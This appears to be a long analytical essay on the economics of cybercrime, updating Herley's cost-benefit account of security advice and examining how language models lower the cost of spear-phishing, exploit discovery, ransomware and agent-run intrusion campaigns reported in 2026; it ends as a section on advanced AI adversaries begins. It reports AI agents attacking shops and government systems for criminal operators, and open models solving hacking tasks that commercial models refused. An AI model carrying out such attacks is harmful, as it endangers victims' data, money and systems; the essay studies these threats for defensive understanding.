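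Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who still used a leaked password were ten times as likely as a random user to have an account hijacked. Suppose the average user has a 1% chance each year of losing 10 hours to a hijacking. A user with a leaked password would then have a 10% chance, and perfect protection would be worth an hour of her time each year. Changing one password takes a few minutes, so a warning sent only to her easily passes Herley's test. Herley had recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk. In the Google study, 26% of the warnings led to a new password.

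Unique passwords protect people against leaks that nobody has discovered yet. A password manager, a program that creates and remembers passwords, now removes most of the effort that Herley counted against unique passwords. He was wrong to call their benefit minor, but his method of weighing effort against benefit gives the right answer with updated figures.

### What people do with browser warnings

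Later evidence supports Herley's claim that most certificate warnings are false alarms. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 300 million error reports from Google Chrome users. Faults in users' devices or networks, such as a clock set to the wrong date, caused more than half of the errors. Careless website owners caused many others, and governments ran 65% of the most visited sites that produced warnings. The reports could not show how common real attacks were, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report.

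Real attacks did happen, though. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, mentions warnings that appeared when the Syrian telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and when attackers in China intercepted connections to Google and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For a dissident, ignoring such a warning could mean prison, a harm that the average user's ten hours of lost time does not reflect.

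People also heed warnings more often than Herley's argument suggests. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users ignored only about a fifth of malware warnings. Felt and colleagues report that Firefox users obeyed nearly 70% of certificate warnings and Chrome users about 30%.

Felt's team then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They replaced the technical terms with one short sentence, gave the safe choice a bright blue button and made the option to continue much less prominent. The share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, although surveys showed that people understood the new text hardly any better. The danger had not changed, and most users could not have explained it. Ignoring the warning now took slightly more effort, which fits an explanation based on effort, but carefully weighing the risk against that effort can't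 explain so large a change.

### Do users weigh the costs?

Herley claims that much security advice is not worth following, and that users reject it for that reason, through what he calls an implicit calculation of costs and benefits. His figures support the first claim. His main evidence for the second is that people ignore the advice, but they would also ignore it if they had never heard of the danger or had put off following it.

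Some users haven't done the calculation. Nisenoff and colleagues surveyed 40 people whose university passwords the researchers had guessed, and most did not know that their accounts were at risk. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) describes a survey that asked more than 6,000 people why they had just obeyed or ignored a real warning. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single reason dominated.

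In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested the second claim by giving 150 people accounts at an imitation bank. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants could earn up to $5 by logging in daily for five days, but they lost everything in the account if they were hacked. The researchers told each person the chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could choose to log in with an extra code sent by text message, which would prevent either 50% or 90% of hacks. Those who finished the first round could play again under new conditions.

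A choice counted as rational if it left the participant better off on average, with time valued at $4.97 an hour. At a 1% risk, a code that stopped half of hacks saved an average of 2.5 cents (0.5 × 0.01 × $5), and at a 50% risk it saved $1.25. Using the code took roughly 25 cents' worth of time, so people at the lowest risk should have refused it and those at the highest risk should have accepted.

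| Stated risk | Rational choices, first round | Rational choices, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | 63% | 75% |
| All participants | 48% | 58% |

Participants could have done as well in the first round by tossing a coin. At the lowest risk, the figures imply that two-thirds took a precaution that was not worth the trouble, the opposite of the mistake that security experts usually complain about. (That share is hard to square with another of the study's results, that people were more likely to choose the code when the stated risk was higher, so it may not be reliable.)

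Costs and risks had some influence. People who were slow to log in during the first round were slightly less likely to choose the code in the second. But the best predictor of a person's second choice was their first, which explained about 35% of the variation. The stated risks and conditions explained between 9% and 15%. Herley's users are rationally bounded, but these participants also showed bounded rationality, since many stuck with their earlier decision after the odds had changed.

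The participants were younger and better educated than most Americans, and they were playing for $5. They also knew their exact risk, which nobody tells a real bank customer. If people choose this unevenly when they have the figures, they probably don't weigh the tradeoffs accurately without them.

The experiment does support Herley's first claim. Redmiles and colleagues used their results to estimate what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered its workers the same kind of code. They assumed that a quarter of workers had a 20% chance of being hacked in a year, that the rest had a 1% chance, and that the code stopped half of hacks. If everyone used it, 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to save $148. (The researchers seem to count the setup time every week. Without it, the cost is about $210, still more than the saving.) If only those who stood to gain used it, they would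 spend $32 and save $128. The researchers stress that the risks are invented, but the example shows how a precaution can be worthwhile for some people even if it wastes most people's time.

### How the official advice changed

Official guidance has since dropped much of what Herley objected to. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services that follow them from requiring a mixture of letters, digits and symbols, or from making users change their passwords at regular intervals. They require a new password only if there is evidence that the old one has been compromised. According to a comparison by Rolling Thunder Security, the 2017 version said only that services "should not" impose rules on the mixture of characters.

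NIST's rules have moved much of the work from users to services. A service must compare each new password with a list of common and leaked ones, limit the number of wrong guesses and let people use password managers. It may no longer ask for the name of a first pet when someone chooses a password. However, NIST has raised the minimum length to 15 characters for a password used on its own, though eight are enough with a second proof of identity.

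Some companies still force users to change their passwords every 90 days. Vicente (2026), in *NIST password guidelines*, warned them that this practice is outdated. Users also still get too much advice. Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, concluded that experts were "unable or unwilling" to decide which precautions mattered most, and so left users to attempt hundreds of them. Herley had called for such a ranking ten years earlier.

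### Passkeys and AI-written scams

A passkey replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device, which she unlocks with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The key works only on the website it was made for, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. The device in effect checks the web address for the user, and Herley estimated that doing this herself would cost her 164 times more than phishing did. Setup takes a little time once, and using a passkey can be quicker than typing a password, so it can meet even a budget of one second a day. Losing the device can still take up the user's time.

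NIST now requires services at its middle level of security to offer at least one login method that resists phishing. Vicente notes that passkeys copied between a user's devices qualify for this level. The highest level requires a key that cannot leave the device.

Looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in emails is another familiar piece of advice that AI has made obsolete. Herley recalled that early phishing emails were full of them, so the advice had seemed sensible. Criminals' writing had already improved by 2009, and language models now write fluent messages in almost any style.

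If AI-written scams claim more victims, users have reason to spend more time on protection, but only on protection that works. Suppose that 1% of users lose ten hours each a year, and that looking for suspicious wording prevents a tenth of those losses. Following that advice is then worth about a tenth of a second of each user's time a day. If the share of victims rose to 10% but the advice prevented only one loss in a hundred, because fraudulent messages no longer contained suspicious wording, it would still be worth a tenth of a second. A passkey would still protect a user if a perfectly written email led her to a fake login page, though it could not stop her from believing the email and sending the money herself.

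## How AI changes the price of a tailored attack

Tailored attacks used to be scarce because they took so much work. In Herley's model, Klara spends an hour on each target. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now do part of that work for a few cents. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examined which attacks could become profitable as a result. They write the value of an attack as

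value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit).

An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. They have also treated their victims alike, because studying each one would take too long. Carlini and colleagues call this a choice between depth and breadth. An attacker could put great effort into one rich target, such as a bank, or run a cheap attack on millions of people, but could almost never do both. Ransomware is a broad attack. Its operators demand money for the victim's files, even if the same computer holds a secret that the victim would pay more to protect.

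Language models could lower the fixed cost of an attack by searching obscure programs for flaws, and raise the profit per victim by reading what is on each victim's computer. They make mistakes, but criminals can tolerate those better than most users can. If a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attack loses only a tenth of its potential value.

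### The cost of an attempt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves doing Klara's job for four people. Looking up each person took 23 minutes on average and writing the email took another ten, about $4.10 of work at the minimum wage Herley used. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) spent about three cents an email.

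A hundredfold fall in the cost of tailoring, to three cents an email, is still not enough for Carl, who sends spam to everyone. By Herley's figures, he could afford to spend less than three thousandths of a cent on tailoring each email, about a thousandth of that cost. Cheap tailoring therefore matters most in attacks on people who are worth more to a criminal than the average recipient of pharmacy spam.

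Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the tool would also take 260 hours of an engineer's time, at a cost of $16,120. With this fixed cost and a low cost for each additional target, spear-phishing starts to look like a scalable attack. They calculated that an attacker on Russian wages who made $136 from each victim would have to target 2,859 people to recover the cost if 7.9% of clicks led to money, 10,213 if 2.35% did, and 54,123 if 0.6% did.

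The team had no data on how often a click on a phishing link earns money, so it used percentages from legitimate online marketing. It also left out the time criminals spend turning a click into money, and acknowledges that this probably makes its profit estimates too high. At the middle percentage, a click is worth an average of $3.20. An attacker on Russian wages would lose money if he spent more than about half an hour on each click, and one on American wages would lose money after three and a half minutes.

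### How many people fall for it

Heiding and colleagues tested their tool on 101 people from in and around universities, who had stated their field of work and were expecting marketing emails. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on a link. The share was 54% for emails that the tool researched and wrote by itself, the same as for an email by human experts, and 56% when a person checked the tool's work.

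The tie with human experts is weaker evidence than it seems. The experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, so the trial did not compare AI with a person who tailored every message. Each group also had only about 25 people.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with about 7,700 people, as part of a university's anti-phishing training. Given only an email address, their program searched the web for information about the address's owner and wrote a message using AI models that ran on the team's own computers. Of the people who received generic emails, 3.9% clicked, compared with 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for emails tailored by hand. The team considers its AI result a lower limit because they did not try to optimize the attack.

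At the click rates in this trial, Klara loses more than half her clicks by using AI instead of writing emails by hand, but she cuts her cost per email by more than 99%. If 2.35% of clicks lead to money, she must make about $720 per victim to break even on emails that each take $4.10 of work by hand, and about $13 per victim on AI-written emails at three cents each.

Some forecasters had expected slower progress. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which AI matched human experts' 30% click rate only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities.

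More detail about the target can make an email more convincing, but the details need to be right. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace alone to a colleague's name and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew the emails were simulated and had supplied the details themselves, whereas a criminal's program has to find them. The tool in Heiding's trial gathered accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets, but in 4% of cases it profiled the wrong person.

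### Choosing whom to attack

Cheaper attempts also make it easier to find victims. Under Herley's base-rate condition, the signs an attacker uses to pick targets must be about T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else, where T is the share of attempts that must succeed to break even and d is the share of people who are viable. If each victim brings in $1,000 and an attempt costs $50, T is 0.05. With one viable person in 10,000, d is 0.0001 and T/d is 500. If the cost of an attempt falls to $0.50, T falls to 0.0005 and T/d to 5.

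In the earlier example of a million people, 50 of the 100 viable ones showed the sign Klara was looking for. She takes $50,000 from those 50, so at $50 an attempt she can break even only if no more than 950 others show the sign too. At $0.50, the same money pays for 100,000 attempts, so she can break even if as many as one in ten of the others show it. An expensive postcode was too common a sign before but might now be good enough. With a test as accurate as a mammogram, she would attack about 65,000 people. She would lose more than $3 million at $50 an attempt and make about $61,000 at $0.50.

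If an attempt cost less than $0.10, T would be smaller than d and she would not need to choose at all.

She would also miss fewer viable people. To calculate how many people she would attack, Herley assumed that each viable person brought in 100 times the cost of a failed attack. The table shows how the results change if a failed attack costs a hundredth as much.

| Viable people in the population | Judgement 90% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
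|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% → 99% | 57% → 98% | 83% → 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% → 82% | 21% → 88% | 59% → 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% → 36% | 4% → 57% | 32% → 83% |

If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker's judgement is 90% accurate, she would now attack 82% of the viable people instead of 5%. She would also attack about 18% of everyone else, so nearly all her attempts would earn nothing. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect that more people will need precautions that used to make sense mainly for senior officials, the wealthy and political dissidents.

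The $0.50 has to cover everything the attacker does before she learns whether someone is viable, including any correspondence. If language models can handle the correspondence too, she no longer has a reason to send the absurd Nigerian letter. In the earlier example, where each correspondence cost $50, the believable letter lost money and the absurd one made a profit. At $0.50, the believable letter makes $19,500 and the absurd one just under $10,000. If Herley's explanation is right, we should expect scammers who automate their correspondence to stop mentioning Nigeria.

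Software can also help attackers choose targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a tool from 2018 that picked out valuable and susceptible social media users and wrote to them about subjects they had posted on. Between 30% and 66% of the recipients clicked. But some people are hard to research. Czybik and colleagues found public information on only 3,310 of their 7,700 participants.

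### Making money from access

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find valuable information after a break-in, using half a million emails from 150 employees of the American energy company Enron. A conventional scanning program found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were actual passwords. The model found more than 600 for $60 to $100, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. They calculated that the model was worth the extra cost if a password was worth more than $0.40. People emailed each other passwords more often when these messages were written, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than the totals.

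The model did about equally well when the team translated a sample of the emails into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional program found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English.

A model could also find secrets that no scanner would recognize. Given all of one employee's emails, it correctly worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Only one of the models available at the time could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

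Searching for rare secrets is still expensive. Researchers ran a model over a million random pictures from the web, at about a cent each, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. Each of those 12 therefore cost more than $800 to find, though a victim's own phone would probably hold a higher proportion of such pictures.

In another test, a model filled in a $500 transfer on a real bank's website for about $3 worth of computing. A thief still could not have completed the transfer this way, because the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients by a second method.

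Extortion lets an attacker get paid without going through a bank. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which language models ran the attack on an infected machine, decided what to do with the files and wrote a ransom note addressed to the victim. The two models tested identified 63% and 69% of the sensitive files planted for the experiment. The reported cost of a complete run, about $0.70, may be too high because it implies a price of $30 per million tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for when people use their models). *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists most leading models at $15 or less.

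Raz and colleagues conclude that gangs could profit from smaller victims they used to ignore. But their $0.70 covers only what happens after the break-in, and it excludes negotiating and collecting the money. Buying access to an organisation's network costs an average of $439, more than 600 times as much. A gang that used such a tool would save the wages it now pays for the work the tool does, but it would still have to pay for the rest.

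### What has changed since 2025

Carlini and colleagues say in their abstract that some of their attacks are too expensive to use widely, and in their conclusion that each was probably still unprofitable "for now". In one example, they searched 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. For $270, a model flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. At $90 per serious flaw, not counting the work of checking all 54 by hand, an attacker would need to make at least nine cents from every user to break even. That is almost as much as criminals once paid for complete control of a home computer.

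They expected prices to keep falling, since the cost of a given level of performance had already dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Another tenfold drop would bring the cost of the Enron password search to between $6 and $10, and the cost of finding a serious flaw in a browser extension to $9.

Models have also become more capable. The ones that Carlini and colleagues used could not demonstrate that the flaws they reported were exploitable, and were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. By May 2026, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), there were public cases of models finding vulnerabilities in mature open-source programs. The paper also cautions that many of the flaws models report may be useless to an attacker, and that computing is only part of the cost of a finished exploit. In Allodi and colleagues' model of attacker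 behavior, mass attackers rely on a few old exploits because new ones are expensive, so they should start to use more exploits as the cost of new ones falls.

Researchers have begun to compare models by the cost of each success. Xu and colleagues cite a tool that broke into a machine within seven minutes. Each run cost $0.30 to $0.60 and 60% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $0.50 to $1. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a spending limit for each attempt.

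| Model | Limit per attempt | Puzzles solved | Published cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86% | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76% | $1.03 |

The true costs seem to be about a third of these, because the paper divides the cost of three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved in one round. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) had listed 55% as the best result on this set of puzzles, though perhaps under different rules.

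A real break-in would usually cost more than solving a puzzle, because a puzzle is certain to have a solution and nobody is defending it. Some of the puzzle solutions may also have been in the models' training data.

Some commercial models refuse this kind of work. Claude Fable 5 declined every puzzle. One version of GPT-5.6 declined 91% of its attempts, but it solved 87% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which anyone can download and run, declined none. Refusals therefore do little to raise the price of an attack for a criminal who can use an open model.

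### Why cheap attacks may earn less than expected

Defenders can use the same tools. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be as high as 15%, which would be unworkable in an office that receives thousands of genuine emails a day. The team concluded in 2024 that language models helped attackers far more than defenders. The version published later, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), also emphasizes the promise of AI-powered defences.

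But defenders may get less for their money. Kassianik and colleagues found that raising DeepSeek's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 improved its score on the hacking puzzles by ten percentage points. On questions about investigating an attack, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 added less than one point. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) estimates that, at current prices, most ways of using language models in a company's security team would lose money. The result depends mainly on how much an accurate model can do without supervision.

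Defenders could also try to raise the attacker's costs. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes a decoy that shows each returning intruder the same fake system, including any changes the intruder made. The design cut the defender's costs by about 63% compared with a simpler AI decoy, but the researchers have not yet measured what it costs the attacker.

Cheap attacks also attract competitors, and only one thief can take a victim's $1,000. If ten attackers find the same people, each can expect an average of $100 per victim. T then rises tenfold, and T/d returns from 5 to 50. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they calculated may last only until people and companies adapt. Competition reduces criminals' profits, but victims are no safer until enough attackers give up.

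Criminals may be slow to adopt AI if real attacks require stealth and discipline, because they would then avoid tools that often fail. Zhuo and colleagues consider this argument and reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, and that criminals have usually adopted automation once it lowered their costs. Real campaigns are better evidence of whether criminals will adopt AI than laboratory prices are.

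Attackers who want money may still be slow to collect it, even if everything else becomes cheap. A thief with only enough money mules to rob 100 people gains nothing when a program finds him 600 passwords instead of 300. Blackmail doesn't need mules, but the victim has to agree to pay, and few of Coveware's clients now pay when attackers have only stolen data. A demand based on a well-chosen secret might succeed more often, but Carlini and colleagues tested only whether a model could find such secrets, not whether anyone would pay to keep them hidden.

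## What AI-assisted attackers did in 2026

When attempts become cheaper, a criminal can attack more people for the same money or attack each one for longer. A well-defended firm has little to fear from a larger number of attackers, because they will still leave hard targets alone, but attackers who persist for longer are a worse problem. In 2026, investigators reconstructed several campaigns in enough detail to see how attackers who used AI spent the savings.

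### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings contain passwords and a map of the network behind it. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the attacker was probably one person or a small group with modest skills who wanted money and used at least two commercial AI services. The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, protected by only a weak password, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the firewalls themselves.

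AI wrote the attacker's tools and step-by-step plans, with expected success rates and time estimates. In several organisations, the attacker copied the network's whole password database and tried to get into the backup servers, as ransomware gangs do before they encrypt anything. But when the attacker met an obstacle, the plan usually failed. The attacker's notes record targets whose owners had installed the updates or closed the ports the attack needed, and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". Amazon's team observed that the attacker then moved on to softer targets "rather than persisting".

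An opportunistic attacker would do this, but cost may not have been the reason. This attacker could not adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, so staying longer might have achieved nothing.

An agent working alone did little better in May. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. After a single command from the operator, the agent chose and attacked targets in a campaign that covered about 460 systems and eight known vulnerabilities. Most of its attempts failed because the owners had installed updates or required a login. The confirmed successes, on three Citrix network devices and 11 other machines, came mostly from the operator's manual work.

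### The price of breaking into an online shop

By the autumn, AI agents were breaking into systems more often. Criminals were using Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents, and the security company NorForge found more than 20 of their Cairn control panels left open to anyone on the internet. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) links 14 of them to a single Chinese-language operation that attacked mostly online shops. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that the operation's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites since 25 September and had succeeded at those of more than 100 companies. The operator had spent roughly $5,000 on AI models and given instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

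*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written for the firm Gambit Security, reconstructs an earlier campaign against online retailers from a server the attacker had used. The $25 in the title is the attacker's cost per attempt, and the cost per breach was about $100.

| | Campaign found by NorForge | Campaign found by Gambit, 10–15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,200 sites | 105 attack projects |
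| Companies breached | 100 | 27 |
| Success rate | 8% | 26% |
| AI cost per attempt | $4.17 | about $25 |
| AI cost per breach | $50 | about $99 |

These costs are rough. Fagerland had no invoices, as Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*. The $25 comes from the operator's own review of 101 completed scans, which cost between $3 and $79 each. Those scans may not be the attacks counted in the table. Neither figure includes the operator's time, server rental or the work of turning access into money. Some of the successes are also based on the agents' own reports, though both companies independently confirmed some of them.

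One operator may have run both campaigns, since both used Cairn with the same DeepSeek model, targeted online shops and used instructions in Chinese. They may therefore not be independent pieces of evidence.

The attacker in the NorForge case must earn an average of more than $50 per breach to make a profit. Access to an organisation's network sold for an average of $439 in early 2026, so a dozen sales at that price would have covered the whole AI bill. But access to a shop's website may be worth much less. Reuters could not establish how much data the intruders took, if any. The farm machinery maker Deere found no sign that they had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the intruders had entered a separate site that held only product support pages. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems to make money from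 it later, but how much that access will earn is unknown.

The operator in the Gambit case did get card records that could be sold. Sela's team traced at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records to two companies. It also found programs that copied card details as customers typed them in on the sites of five companies, which may include the first two. Sela estimates that the operator spent between $12,000 and $18,000 on AI. Selling the stolen records at three cents each would cover even the higher sum.

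Automation also helped attackers choose victims. According to a typical task description on the NorForge panels, the targets were genuine shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and software had already checked that each one accepted orders. In terms of Herley's base-rate condition, the operator had raised the density of viable targets before spending $4 on any of them.

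### A day at each site

The agents in these campaigns were far more patient than the attacker who went after firewalls. Successful break-ins in the NorForge case took just under 23 hours on average, and Antipov reports that some jobs ran for more than five days. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched old records of the company's other systems and found a control panel. They noticed a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Sela credits the AI tools with "patience, persistence, and creativity" that few human attackers would keep up in this kind of work.

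Klara, Herley's targeted attacker, had a budget of one hour per person. At the minimum wage he used, 23 hours of her time would cost $167, excluding failed attempts, whereas the agents' cost of $50 per breach includes them.

An attacker gives up later when each extra hour costs less, so a site that once had to withstand an hour of a criminal's attention may now have to withstand a day or more. But the campaigns as a whole were still opportunistic. Cairn works on a target until it succeeds, runs out of time or gets an order to stop, and about eleven out of twelve sites in the NorForge case had not been compromised when Reuters reported the numbers. The operator in the Gambit case decided where to put in more effort. One prompt to an agent, in Sela's translation, was "read the report, is there anything worth doing here?"

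The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations that the security company TrendAI analysed. In the most automated one, a platform divided the work among 44 agents, which probed at least 19 organisations in a short period and wrote a report on each in the same format. TrendAI's investigators in Japan similarly concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

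Another of the Japanese operations suggests that attackers' AI costs could fall further. Its operator attacked companies' AI systems, apparently to get large amounts of computing power cheaply. An attacker who runs agents on a victim's computers pays little for extra hours, which weakens the main reason to stop.

### The October surge

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to break-ins, insure against them or sell technology, and most reported a dramatic increase in breaches in October 2026. Many put the increase at between 30% and 100%, compared with October 2025 or with the rest of 2026. The table gives the results for individual firms listed in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

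| Firm | What it counted | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on the year |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on the year |
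| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on the year, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on the year |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on the year |

The largest increases are partly increases in requests for help, which are a poor measure of attacks when firms have no room for new clients. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had between January and June. A victim turned away by one firm will call another, so several firms may count the same break-in.

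These totals also don't separate attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. The firms had good reason to suspect AI, since agents that could run long operations had become freely available, but they also sell protection against AI-assisted attacks. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. The number of lower-level intrusions Rapid7 handled had risen sharply, while the number of severe ones had stayed level. Its total incidents rose 41%, so severe cases fell by more than a quarter as a share of its work.

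Rapid7's figures are what one would expect if cheap attacks mainly increased the number of attackers. Sophos's figures are harder to interpret. It handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so the average case took longer, perhaps because intruders had got further or because customers asked for more work.

Incident counts also leave out the size of each loss. On 29 October, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about seven times the total ransoms Chainalysis had traced for 2025. Monthly losses could therefore reach a record even if the number of severe incidents stayed level.

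Criminals may have been short of staff too. Segal described an American firm that had agreed to pay a ransom, only for the gang to reply, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is one anecdote, and the gang may have been stalling for some other reason. But if it is typical, agents had sped up the break-ins while gangs still needed people to negotiate and collect the money. A shortage of negotiators would limit a gang's income just as a shortage of money mules does. It would also make the gang quicker to give up on a difficult victim, because its negotiators could spend that time collecting from victims who had already agreed to pay.

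### The attack that did not come

Attackers got what looked like an ideal opportunity in October. On the 21st, the team behind PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Word leaked early, and European governments took websites offline.

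Few flaws could give an attacker access to more new machines than the PHP2Shell flaws, so under Allodi and colleagues' model, an exploit for them should have paid well. But attackers had not exploited them on a mass scale by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The only confirmed successes were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

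Five days is a short time, and attackers who break in quietly may go undetected for months. Several explanations fit the model. Website owners had an unusually strong warning and may have fixed the flaws before an exploit could pay for itself, or criminals may already have had enough other ways to break in. The episode at least suggests that finding a serious flaw with AI is still a different problem from making money from it on a large scale.

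### Looking for an attacker who stayed

Investigators are also least likely to see an attacker who persists against one organisation. They learned of most of these campaigns because the attackers had been careless. The firewall attacker kept plans and victims' data on a public server, and NorForge's criminals left their control panels open. TrendAI's evidence also came from exposed servers. In the Unit 42 case, the agent accidentally published the operator's tools. Fagerland saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored activity on the panels, but assumed that such attackers would know how to secure them. The evidence therefore comes disproportionately from people running cheap, large-scale attacks, and a patient, careful attacker could be missing from it altogether.

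The closest documented case to a persistent attack is a series of break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) summarises an investigation by Gambit Security. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for about three-quarters of the commands run remotely on the agencies' systems. A separate program sent data from 305 internal servers to an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 reports on their contents. The attacker also had 20 exploits for 20 different vulnerabilities, far more than the one per program version that the work-averse model predicts for mass attackers. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026), the stolen records covered 195 million identities.

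AI made this attack cheaper to sustain, but people kept directing it. Investigators recovered 1,088 prompts and 5,317 resulting commands from 34 sessions, so somebody gave a new instruction about every five commands. The attack spread across nine agencies, and Gambit thought ordinary measures such as updates and new passwords would have limited it.

Sources disagree about why the attacker kept going for about seven weeks. VPNCentral cites an article in Dark Reading, a security news site, in which Gambit described a small group with no obvious financial motive. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) instead calls the attack financially motivated crime by a single operator. If Dark Reading's account is right, the need to make a profit never limited this attack. Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the break-ins when Dark Reading wrote about them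 in March.

Agents did more of the work in an attack on Taiwan's government in July, but the attack was much shorter. Softprom reports that up to eight agents attacked in twelve waves over four days. They started from a single government website and found 21 connected systems, then took control of 85 accounts and reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The security company Dream, which reconstructed the attack, called it nearly autonomous, while Taiwan's digital ministry said agents had only assisted. The agents kept returning but also spread to new organisations, so it is hard to tell whether they were persisting against one target or looking for easier ones.

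None of these investigations found an agent that someone had left attacking one organisation for weeks. The longest unattended attempts were the Cairn jobs that ran for more than five days. A criminal has reason to stop around then even if computing is cheap. In the NorForge campaign, about $4 bought a one-in-twelve chance of breaking into a new shop. Spending another $4 on a site that had already held out for five days would make sense only if the chance of success were better than that, and the sites that hold out longest tend to have the best defences.

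## An AI adversary with a single target

Most people get by with imperfect security because most attackers stop when an attack no longer pays. It is tempting to conclude that people could also trust advanced AI systems without being able to block everything such a system might try. That conclusion rests on four premises:

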